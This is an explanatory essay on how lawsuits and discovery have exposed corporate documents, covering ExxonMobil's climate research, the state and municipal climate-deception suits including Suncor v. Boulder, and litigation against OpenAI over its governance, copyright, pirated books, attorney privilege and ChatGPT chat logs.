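Heating here means the extra energy trapped by human emissions, in watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7. On this test, 12 of the 16 projections matched the observations. Some projections came from the same graph. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second, which is why they report a range of 63% to 83%.

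They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect forecast and zero means a forecast no better than assuming no warming. The average was 67% on both tests. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first test.

The accuracy of the forecasts does not show how confident Exxon was in 1982, because nobody there could have known how well they would turn out. Five of the twelve documents were also public. The study is most useful for judging what executives later said about climate models. In 1985 an Exxon scientist internally described the company's modeling as "state of the art", but in 2000 Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

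### A much smaller file than tobacco's

Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents, 22 of which ExxonMobil had posted itself. Minnesota's lawyers got 33 million pages from the tobacco industry. A court made the tobacco companies search their files for whole categories of documents, including ones they didn't want found. The journalists could read only documents that had reached an archive or that a former employee had kept and was willing to share. Many of the people who helped them were scientists proud of their work at Exxon, so the papers may reveal more about its research than about its public relations.

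The reporters also had no way to challenge a claim of privilege. If Exxon's lawyers advised on the "Exxon Position", their advice is still secret. In the tobacco cases, some of the best evidence of fraud was in papers the companies had withheld as privileged.

The reporters also could not make anyone answer questions under oath. LeVine declined to discuss his 1989 presentation. Of the six surviving members of the board that heard it, one declined to comment and the Los Angeles Times could not reach the other five. A plaintiff's lawyer could have asked a judge to order LeVine to testify about what the directors said after the presentation.

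But the journalists never had to sign a protective order, so they could publish whatever they found. Their work took about a year, and they didn't first have to persuade a judge that Exxon had broken a law.

### Investigations and Congress

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed ExxonMobil in 2015, and Massachusetts also investigated. In 2016 the attorneys general of 17 states and territories said they were exploring ways to work together on climate cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, opened an inquiry that year and later dropped it without making ExxonMobil change its accounts.

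The company's allies also used subpoenas. Columbia's reporting project had received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which also helped pay for the 2017 study. Lamar Smith, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, accused the fund, seven other nonprofits and the attorneys general of conspiring against free speech and demanded their private correspondence. When they refused, he subpoenaed all eight nonprofits and two of the attorneys general, according to the funders' account in The New York Review of Books.

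After control of the House changed hands, its oversight committee requested documents and testimony in 2021 from ExxonMobil, other oil companies and their trade associations. The committee's Democrats published some of what they received. One file, an email chain ending with Freeman (2018), an ExxonMobil employee, concerns a search of social media for posts about the company and ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for conservative state legislators. The email is mundane, but it is decades newer than most of the papers the journalists found. Its serial number is above 765,000, which suggests that the company handed over a great many pages.

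The effect of the revelations on public opinion is harder to trace. The oil industry's reputation in the Harris polls had already collapsed by 2011, so the 2015 stories can't have caused the collapse. ExxonMobil had also publicly conceded in 2007 that climate change was happening and that fossil fuels were largely responsible, so the documents could embarrass the company over its past but could not force a new admission like the one the lawsuits forced from Liggett. In an experiment by Cooper and Nownes, which Supran and Oreskes cite, reading a real ExxonMobil advertorial substantially affected how important people considered an issue. This suggests that the advertisements worked, but it isn't evidence that exposing them undoes the effect.

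### New York's case against ExxonMobil

New York was the first state to take ExxonMobil to trial, and the state lost. The case was about whether the company misled investors between late 2013 and 2016 about how it prepared for future climate laws, not about its conduct in the 1980s.

ExxonMobil had told investors that it used a "proxy cost" of carbon, an estimate of what such laws would add to the price of energy. It used this figure, about $80 a ton by 2040 for wealthy countries, to forecast demand for oil and gas. When it evaluated individual projects, a separate team supplied different figures for the cost of their emissions. The state said the company had led investors to believe it was planning more cautiously than it was.

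New York's Martin Act was unusually favorable to the state. The attorney general had to show only that an ExxonMobil statement was misleading and that a reasonable investor would have considered it important, not that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any investor had relied on the statement. ExxonMobil also produced millions of pages and dozens of witnesses over three and a half years, which gave the state evidence the journalists had lacked.

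Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on December 10, 2019, after twelve days of testimony from eighteen witnesses. His decision, which the company's lawyer Anderson (2020) sent to a federal appeals court, sharply criticized the state's evidence. The attorney general's office had promised to call investors who had been misled, but no investor testified to having been misled. The state did not show that the reports at the center of the case had moved the share price or that analysts had noticed them. It had dropped its two ordinary fraud claims after the evidence was presented, and it did not appeal the ruling.

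The loss shows that access to a company's files does not guarantee a successful case. Minnesota's lawyers chose claims that made forty years of the tobacco industry's conduct relevant, while New York ended up arguing about how ExxonMobil had described two sets of cost estimates. Ostrager noted that Schneiderman had made "politically motivated statements" about the company. ExxonMobil used the ruling to support its own suit, which accused the attorneys general of punishing it for its views.

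The verdict did not clear ExxonMobil of misleading the public about climate science. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for its emissions. He had no reason to decide whether the 1988 memo or the advertorials were deceptive. States and cities have since raised those questions in their own suits.

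## Climate suits by states and cities

In July 2017, two California counties and the city of Imperial Beach sued 37 fossil fuel companies over sea level rise. States, cities and tribes have filed similar suits since, and more than two dozen are pending. The suits could give plaintiffs the power to make oil companies search their files, which the journalists who exposed Exxon's research never had. But after nine years none has reached trial, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). That excludes New York's case against ExxonMobil, which concerned what the company told investors about its planning.

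### Why plaintiffs sue over deception

Most local governments that sue want money for damage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018 for nuisance and trespass, among other claims. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as safe roads. Trespass includes causing something, such as floodwater, to enter someone's land. For either claim, Boulder has to show that the companies' conduct caused its losses.

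Consumer protection laws require less proof. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019 for misleading the state's consumers and investors, and under its statute the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody was injured. A judge held in 2021 that the company's advertisements only had to be misleading, not false, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The state is asking for penalties, legal costs and an order against further deception, but not for the cost of sea walls.

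Plaintiffs who want damages for warming usually also accuse the companies of deception, largely because of two earlier defeats. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped several states from suing power companies over their emissions under federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop themselves. It held that the Clean Air Act had replaced those rules. The next year an appeals court applied the same reasoning to Kivalina, an Alaskan village that had sued energy companies for the cost of moving from its eroding coast. A city that sues over emissions today can expect defendants to cite both rulings.

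Fraud, by contrast, is traditionally a matter for state law, and states had already sued cigarette and opioid makers over it. A deception claim also fits oil companies better than a claim over emissions, because drivers and power plants burn most of the fuel that the companies sell. Deception claims also make a company's private knowledge relevant, which is how Minnesota's lawyers got decades of tobacco company files.

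The accusation of deception still depends on emissions. Boulder's losses came from a warmer climate, and deception could have warmed the climate only by increasing emissions. Courts have disagreed about the suits mainly because some judges focus on the alleged lies and others on the emissions.

### Which court hears the case

The companies tried to move nearly every suit from state to federal court, where they expected judges to be more receptive to the argument that climate change is a federal matter. A defendant can do this if the complaint really depends on federal law. ExxonMobil tried it in Massachusetts, but in March 2020 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, reportedly remarking that the issue was not "in any substantial doubt".

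Baltimore's experience was more typical. It sued in 2018, and the dispute over whether the case belonged in state or federal court reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2021 on a narrow question about what an appeals court could review. The companies kept losing on which court should hear the case, and in April 2023 the justices declined to hear their appeals in Baltimore's case, Boulder's and several others. The dispute had let the companies avoid opening their files for about five years.

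New York City gave up this protection by filing its own suit in federal court in 2018. A judge dismissed it that year.

### Whether the state has power over the company

A state court can hear a claim against an out-of-state company only if the claim is connected with something the company did in that state. ExxonMobil argued that this connection was missing in Massachusetts when the attorney general demanded documents for an investigation, before the state sued. The state's highest court rejected the argument and upheld the demand, according to the Climate Litigation Database. After the state sued, the trial judge found that the consumer claims arose from advertising through service stations that carried the company's brand.

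The objection has delayed suits more often than it has defeated them. *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, from the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the plaintiffs, has a separate category for suits still in discovery on this point alone. The best-known dismissals, of the suits by New York City, Baltimore and New Jersey, were on other grounds.

### Preemption

Preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state law, has ended more of these suits than any other argument. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit. It reasoned that federal common law had always governed disputes over pollution crossing state lines, and that when Congress replaced that law with the Clean Air Act, it did not extend state law to an area where it had never applied. The court also thought penalizing emissions abroad would interfere with foreign policy. Judges in Baltimore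 and New Jersey dismissed suits on similar grounds in 2024 and 2025.

Hawaii's supreme court reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 and let Honolulu's suit continue. It reasoned that federal common law on the subject no longer existed and so could not override state law, and that Honolulu was challenging deceptive marketing, not trying to control emissions. In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

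The ruling in New York's case avoids the odd result of Congress passing a federal law about air pollution and thereby leaving global warming to fifty sets of state courts. But judges normally look for preemption in what Congress wrote, and the appeals court relied on judge-made law that it agreed had been replaced. The ruling in Honolulu's case depends more on accepting that the suit is about marketing.

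The newest ruling favors the plaintiffs. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, is seeking more than $51 billion from ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron and others. Multnomah County (2026) reported that on November 2 Judge Adele Ridenour denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss, rejecting the preemption argument among others.

### Causation and shares of the damage

No state or city has yet had to prove at trial that an oil company caused its losses. Kivalina's case shows how the attempt could fail. In 2009, before the appeals court took up the Clean Air Act, a trial judge dismissed the village's suit partly because it could not trace the erosion to the particular companies it had sued.

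Scientists can now estimate what share of warming came from each company's products, but that doesn't establish how much damage its deception caused. If warming cost a county $100 million and one company's fuel produced 3% of all emissions, its share by emissions would be $3 million. If the company's lies accounted for only a tenth of its sales, its share would fall to $300,000. But if the industry's lies delayed laws that would have cut everybody's emissions by a tenth, the companies that lied would together have caused roughly $10 million of the damage. The result depends almost entirely on what governments and customers would have done if they had known the truth.

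Tobacco companies raised the same difficulty when they asked whether honesty would have made "a real-world difference" to smokers. Causation is harder to prove for the climate plaintiffs, who have to account for decades of energy policy as well as individual choices. The deception claim therefore helps them avoid preemption but makes causation harder to prove.

Multnomah County also argues that the industry's deception left it unprepared for the extreme heat of June 2021, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Oregon county's Big Oil lawsuit moves toward discovery and trial*. This argument avoids part of the problem, because the county would have to show only that it would have prepared better if it had been properly warned. That claim is easier to test against the county's own records, though it would probably justify a much smaller award.

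### *Suncor v. Boulder*

On May 12, 2025, Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let Boulder's suit proceed, with reasoning much like that of Hawaii's court. ExxonMobil and Suncor asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether federal law rules out state claims for injuries caused by the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the global climate, and in February 2026 it agreed to hear the case. The justices added the question of whether they had jurisdiction (*Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, 2026). Normally they can review only the final judgments of state courts, and the Colorado ruling had merely allowed the suit to continue.

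Justice Samuel Alito withdrew a week before the October 5 argument, leaving eight justices. Alito owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips and had been expected to side with the defendants, according to Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*.

Kannon Shanmugam, arguing for the companies, said the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from regulating conduct outside its borders, or allowing suits over it, even when that conduct causes harm within the state. The companies also relied on the Clean Air Act. They had warned in their last brief that the suit would let juries decide energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*.

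The Trump administration sent a lawyer to argue for the companies. Its position was somewhat awkward, because the Environmental Protection Agency had recently said it lacked authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the same act. The justices spent little time on this point.

Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Justice Elena Kagan compared the claims with those against tobacco and opioid makers, but suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to hold the companies responsible for excessive emissions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. In an older case, for example, the Court held that Vermont landowners could sue a New York paper mill over water pollution only under New York's law. Boulder's best answer is that it is suing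 over how the companies sold fuel, not over how anybody burned it.

The broad constitutional argument went badly. Kagan asked Shanmugam what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue at home over harm caused by conduct elsewhere. The justices also doubted whether the Court had jurisdiction yet. Shanmugam acknowledged that the companies' only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves, and even Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, questioned both sides on the issue.

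The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. If it finds that it lacks jurisdiction, Boulder's suit goes back to Colorado. A four-to-four tie would also leave the Colorado ruling in place, without setting a precedent for other states.

A clear win for the companies could end most of the suits that seek damages for warming. Massachusetts's suit, which has produced the most interesting documents, may be among the most likely to survive. It seeks penalties for misleading advertising, and the companies asked only about claims "seeking relief for injuries" caused by emissions.

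### What discovery has produced

Massachusetts is well ahead of the other plaintiffs in discovery. Connecticut sued ExxonMobil for consumer fraud in 2020. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon, Sending Climate Deception Case Toward Trial* (2025) reports that the case went to discovery only in late November 2025, when a judge rejected the company's motions to strike the suit. Multnomah County's case is moving toward discovery. Boulder, which sued before any of them, is still waiting for discovery to begin.

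In April 2022 Massachusetts and ExxonMobil jointly asked the court for a protective order. Their *Joint Motion for Entry of Confidentiality Stipulation and Protective Order* proposed that only "Qualified Persons" could see documents stamped confidential, and that they could use them only in that case. ExxonMobil could keep the confidential stamps it had put on documents in earlier litigation. But the two sides could not seal a court filing just by agreeing to it. They would have to follow the state's ordinary rules on sealing, and a confidential stamp would create no presumption in favor of secrecy.

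That limit on secrecy mattered in early 2026, when ExxonMobil asked the judge to restrict the state's planned depositions, which covered hundreds of topics, some dating back nearly 50 years. The company called this a "massive fishing expedition" (Manganis, 2026, *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*). The state responded on April 15, using documents from discovery to show why the topics were relevant. Minnesota's lawyers had made tobacco documents public in the same way.

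In August 2025 the state's lawyers questioned Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on ExxonMobil's program to make fuel from algae. They asked him about a 2018 press release that promoted the fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. He testified that every clause was "patently false" and added, "And I told them so." *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) reports this testimony and quotes an internal memo on the aim of making consumers "[b]elieve ExxonMobil is committed to helping solve climate change." Regunberg wrote the piece with David Arkush; both are advocates, and it argues for the suits.

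Weissman's testimony is good evidence that an expert objected, but he gave it seven years after the press release, and an email from 2018 would be stronger evidence. The memo on its own proves little, since most companies want customers to think well of them. It would be more damaging if the people who approved the advertising had heard Weissman's objections. The state can ask them under oath whether they had.

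The third item is a 1992 paper on how global warming would affect Exxon's drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. It predicted that if the ice became less severe, offshore work would be "easier and less costly". The Los Angeles Times had covered Exxon's Arctic planning in 2015, though Regunberg treats the paper as a revelation. The algae evidence adds more, because it concerns advertising from the past decade, for which the journalists had almost no internal documents.

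Few people noticed the April filing for months, and *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported on it in October. By then lawyers had used the Massachusetts evidence in Boulder's case. In August 2026 a group of scholars that included Naomi Oreskes and Geoffrey Supran, who had studied Exxon's old papers, filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae* in support of Boulder. It cited Weissman's deposition and a 2017 email in which a senior ExxonMobil scientist discussed advertising claims about carbon capture, a technology for trapping emissions. Although the protective order would have kept the Massachusetts lawyers from passing confidential papers to Boulder, anyone can quote a public court filing.

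Massachusetts has also won a small dispute over privilege. In April 2025 the judge ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to produce two documents from its work for ExxonMobil. One was a draft presentation with comments by an ExxonMobil lawyer, and the other contained notes of interviews with ExxonMobil's lawyers. The judge found that ExxonMobil had not shown that McKinsey's business advice was necessary for the company's communications with those lawyers. The simplest reason Minnesota's special master gave for releasing tobacco research was similar, that business work is not legal advice. Massachusetts did not need the crime-fraud exception, but it got only two documents, while Minnesota got about 39,000.

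ExxonMobil has sought discovery from Massachusetts too. In July 2024 the judge refused to make the state hand over its agreements with other attorneys general or its agencies' internal emails about buying fossil fuels. He had already barred the company from arguing that the state had singled it out. But he also refused to make ExxonMobil answer further questions about oil reserves that climate policy might strand in the ground.

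Minnesota's tobacco case went from complaint to trial in less than three and a half years, and by then the state had obtained 33 million pages of documents. Massachusetts was still arguing about the scope of depositions six and a half years after it sued ExxonMobil. Part of the delay came from a fight over whether the case belonged in federal court, and more came from ExxonMobil's claim that the suit punished it for taking part in public debate, which the state's highest court rejected in May 2022. The public has seen only a few of the documents from the case, and a settlement would not release the rest unless the state insisted on it, as Minnesota did.

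### Efforts to stop the suits

The federal government has sued states to keep them from suing oil companies. In the spring of 2025 the Justice Department brought cases against Hawaii and Michigan before either had filed a climate suit. Hawaii filed the next day, and Michigan has since brought an antitrust case. The administration has also gone to court to stop Minnesota's 2020 climate suit. The Center for Climate Integrity reports that Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss the federal government's arguments as "vague" and "flimsy".

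Congress could end the suits whatever the Supreme Court decides. In September 2026, three weeks before the Boulder argument, Republican members introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from climate suits, according to Inside Climate News. Regunberg says the industry is also lobbying state legislatures for immunity. Sanders (2026), in *They're pulling out all the stops*, describes a coordinated campaign by the industry and its allies, though she writes for a site published by the Center for Climate Integrity.

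Supporters of Boulder can fairly ask why the industry needs a new law if federal law already bars the suits. But a company facing dozens of suits would want certainty even if it thought federal law barred them, so the bills are not an admission that it doesn't. The tobacco companies also sought protection from Congress, but they offered money and limits on their marketing in return. The McCain bill still fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, and a shield law for oil companies would ordinarily need 60 votes too.

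A shield law could end suits before discovery, which would keep company documents from being disclosed as well as protect the companies from damages. Regunberg thinks the companies fear the evidence as much as the verdicts. That is plausible, but the money at stake is enough on its own to explain their efforts to get such a law.

### What the suits cost shareholders

Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics examined the effect of climate litigation on share prices in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2024). They looked at 108 lawsuits between 2005 and 2021 against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. For the days around each filing or ruling, they estimated how the company's shares would have moved given the movement of the market as a whole, and subtracted that from what actually happened:

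abnormal return = actual return − expected return

On average, a new suit or an unfavorable decision left a company's value 0.41% below what was expected. For the largest fossil fuel and cement producers, the drop was 0.57% after a filing and 1.5% after an unfavorable judgment. For a company worth $400 billion, those losses would be about $2.3 billion and $6 billion.

An oil company's shares often move by more than 1% in a day for unrelated reasons, so the effect can be detected only as an average over many cases. The study covers climate suits of many kinds and ends before Massachusetts published anything from discovery, so it can't show how investors react to embarrassing documents. The size of the share-price losses suggests that investors don't expect the plaintiffs to collect much. Multnomah County alone is asking its defendants for more than $51 billion.

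## What lawsuits have brought out of AI companies

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. Less than three years later, the public could read messages in which people at both companies discussed how chatbots would hurt news publishers. Massachusetts took more than twice as long to publish evidence from its suit against ExxonMobil. Copyright cases belong in federal court, so OpenAI could not spend years arguing about which court should hear the case.

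The documents that lawsuits have brought out of AI companies mostly concern money, control and copying. Few concern safety, because the claims in a suit determine which files are relevant, as Minnesota's lawyers understood in 1994. A publisher can win a copyright case without proving that a chatbot is dangerous, so its lawyers have little right to ask for safety test results.

### Musk's suit and OpenAI's governance

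Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business without telling him. The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment. Both made the founders' private plans relevant, so Musk's lawyers could ask for emails, texts and Brockman's journal.

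The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, and lawyers introduced hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Some of the material was merely embarrassing, such as Altman's texts with a former OpenAI executive, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported became the subject of parody songs.

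The trial also produced evidence on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, only to take him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a board member, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". When Musk's lawyers questioned him about it under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that much of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo is therefore better evidence of what Sutskever believed than of what Altman had done.

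The memo about Altman's honesty is probably the closest Musk's case came to addressing safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to overrule the business for the sake of the mission, but it could not do so if the chief executive misled it. The memo does not show, however, that any particular model was dangerous or that the company hid a test result.

Musk lost on May 18, 2026. According to the Daily Journal, the nine jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, finding that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, denied that Musk had lost on a technicality and said Musk had been saving the claims to use against a competitor. Musk called the verdict a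 "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

Nobody has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable mission. But the exhibits shown in open court stayed public even though Musk lost. A settlement just before trial would have kept far more from the public. Musk had an unusual reason not to settle. He owned a rival AI company and stood to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment even if he won no money.

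Musk's case also helped other plaintiffs. The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI over copyright first learned of Brockman's journal when the court unsealed documents that mentioned it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They asked for the journal on January 30, 2026, and in March the magistrate judge in their case, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of it.

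### Business motives in the publishers' case

The copyright suits against OpenAI, most of them now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, depend on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the copy harms the market for the original. The publishers therefore wanted evidence of how the companies had expected chatbots to affect news sites.

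On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a jury. The public versions of their briefs had traffic figures and executives' comments blacked out, according to PPC Land. On September 17, a version of the publishers' 92-page brief became public with most of the damaging passages restored.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were an "existential threat" to publishers. He called the products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Brockman described the company's models as "excellent at news". *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots give people information they would once have visited the source to get.

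Microsoft found that people who used its chatbot, Copilot, clicked through to the sites of The New York Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often than people who used its search engine, Bing. Part of that gap could be because people who type a newspaper's name into a search engine are usually trying to reach its site. But a Microsoft document also described the company's AI content strategy as having started a "doom loop" that would damage its own models as well as the web.

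Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in ...". Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, pointed out that Hecht is a research scientist and not a top executive, but the headline of Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, presented his remarks as an admission by both companies. Hecht was giving a moral opinion, while the judge must decide whether the training was illegal. Turley's messages matter more because he ran the product and was describing its effect on the market, which is part of the legal test.

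They also show a concealment gap, though not one about safety. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a timeline the company updated after the unsealing, maintains that AI training and use "do not substitute for, or harm, the markets for the original works". OpenAI can reply that the publishers picked a few sentences out of a large file and that Turley was speculating about competition, not analyzing copyright. Even so, it is hard to see how both Turley's statement and the timeline's could be right about news.

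### Pirated books

The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft have concentrated on how the companies got the books. Their September 2026 motion accuses the companies of pirating the books and trading them with each other "as currency", according to the Authors Guild. Stein has not ruled on that accusation. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), his earlier decision on privilege, describes how OpenAI obtained some of its books. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated copies from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI assembled them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022.

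Deleting the files did not clearly help OpenAI. Wang treated the deletion as possible evidence that the company knew it was breaking the law. But the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) noted that another judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library, in a suit by authors that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The blog concluded that AI companies would be in trouble whether they kept such files or deleted them. This overstates the problem a little, because deleting files looks bad only if the company did it to hide something, which is why the authors suing OpenAI wanted to know its reasons.

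A copyright owner can collect up to $150,000 for each work if the copying was willful, and normally no more than $30,000 if it wasn't. For 10,000 books, those limits come to $1.5 billion and $300 million.

OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors, in a March 2024 letter, that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", and they repeated this in a letter to the court in April. In January 2025, an in-house lawyer, Michael Trinh, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's outside lawyers then told him not to answer further questions, on the grounds that the answers were privileged. In June the company withdrew the two letters and replaced them with versions that left out the reason. By July it said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

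### Whether OpenAI lost its privilege

In October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of a disputed set of emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. These were about training, the deletion of the Library Genesis material and ways to get more books. She found that most of them did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Tobacco companies had to disclose much of their research for the same reason.

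The messages between OpenAI and its lawyers were harder to get. On November 24, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege over 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion, and over those that mentioned Library Genesis. She had three grounds:

1. OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons, non-use, and could not then hide the others.
2. It had changed its story so often that its privilege claim was a "moving target".
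3. By denying that it had infringed willfully, it had claimed to have acted in good faith, and it could not do that while concealing what its lawyers had told it.

At a January hearing, Stein told OpenAI that its shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on February 6 he set Wang's order aside and rejected all three grounds.

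He reasoned that OpenAI had not disclosed any legal advice by saying that nobody was using the datasets, because that statement doesn't reveal anything a lawyer said. He also thought the company had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers, even if it had described that claim badly. On the third ground, he distinguished denying an accusation from offering a defense. The authors have to prove willfulness, and OpenAI can deny it without relying on its lawyers. It would lose the privilege only if it told the jury that its staff had believed the copying was legal.

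To get this ruling, OpenAI promised not to present a good-faith defense. Its employees can't testify that they thought they were acting lawfully, and it can't ask for damages to be reduced to $200 a work as an innocent infringer. It can still argue fair use. *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies* (Whitford, 2026) describes the decision as reassuring for AI companies that want to protect their lawyers' advice and avoid maximum damages.

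The authors had also invoked the crime-fraud exception, and both judges rejected it. After privately reading a sample of the communications, Wang reasoned that any advice about deleting the books must have come after the alleged crime of downloading them, so it could not have furthered that crime. Stein agreed that the authors had not shown probable cause to believe the advice was meant to conceal criminal infringement. OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over, which helped its case, though the authors contend that the copies are incomplete. The tobacco plaintiffs could point to a deception that was still going on when the lawyers gave their advice, but OpenAI had downloaded the books four years before it deleted them.

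Stein's ruling is persuasive on the law, but the public still can't tell whether the lawyers' messages support OpenAI's explanation. If non-use was an ordinary business reason, OpenAI was wrong to say that all its reasons were privileged, and Stein did call its lawyers' instruction to Trinh improper. Rebecca Roiphe, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, asked why the company was fighting so hard if the messages confirmed its innocent explanation. One possible answer is that companies resist giving up privilege even over harmless messages, because waiving it on one subject can lead to losing it on others.

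### The chat logs

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what the chatbot told its users, to find out how often it copied their articles. According to OpenAI, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The dispute later narrowed to 20 million. OpenAI offered to search these itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her order, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

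OpenAI objected that ChatGPT's users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. This was a much stronger objection than any the tobacco companies had, because the logs contain what users typed about their health and marriages, while Philip Morris's files contained memos by its own scientists. OpenAI removed identifying details and restricted access to the data so that the plaintiffs could copy or print only what was directly relevant to the case. Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in its own litigation.

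These controls also limit what anyone can learn about safety from the logs. Twenty million conversations would probably include some in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. A newspaper's lawyer who found one would have no obvious right to copy it, because it would not bear on copyright.

OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles that the companies had taken, which doesn't conflict with OpenAI's figure because it measures what went into the model rather than what came out. In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs should be better evidence of what the models did without the filter.

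On July 9, 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the court to punish it. They had just questioned one of its employees under oath. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported their claim that the employee's testimony showed OpenAI could have searched its training data and logs all along. A lawyer for the Daily News said the company had misrepresented this ability to the court for two years. The publishers also accused it of deleting logs.

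If the claim is true, OpenAI's conduct resembles Philip Morris's denial that it had indexes when it had databases. But most of the testimony is still redacted, so outsiders can't compare it with what OpenAI told the judge. The company has denied wrongdoing in the case generally. Lawyers also have a tactical reason to ask for sanctions, because sanctions can weaken the other side at trial.

### Disappearing messages and models that can't be photocopied

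Minnesota's lawyers could read memos from the 1950s because the tobacco companies had kept paper files. Many technology workers now use chat programs that delete messages after a set time. In a February 2026 court filing, OpenAI accused xAI, Musk's AI company, of letting such tools destroy evidence in a suit that xAI had brought. The accusation came from a litigation opponent, and rivals in this industry make many of them. In June, a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

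Deleting messages is legal until a company should expect a lawsuit, and from then on it has to keep anything relevant. If it fails to take reasonable steps to keep messages and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the loss. The judge can tell jurors to assume the messages were damaging only after finding that the company meant to keep them from its opponent. That is hard to prove when a program deletes everything automatically, so a company that turns on automatic deletion before anyone threatens to sue may never face a penalty.

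Even so, deletion doesn't always work. Sutskever testified that he had sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, but Musk's lawyers questioned him about it anyway.

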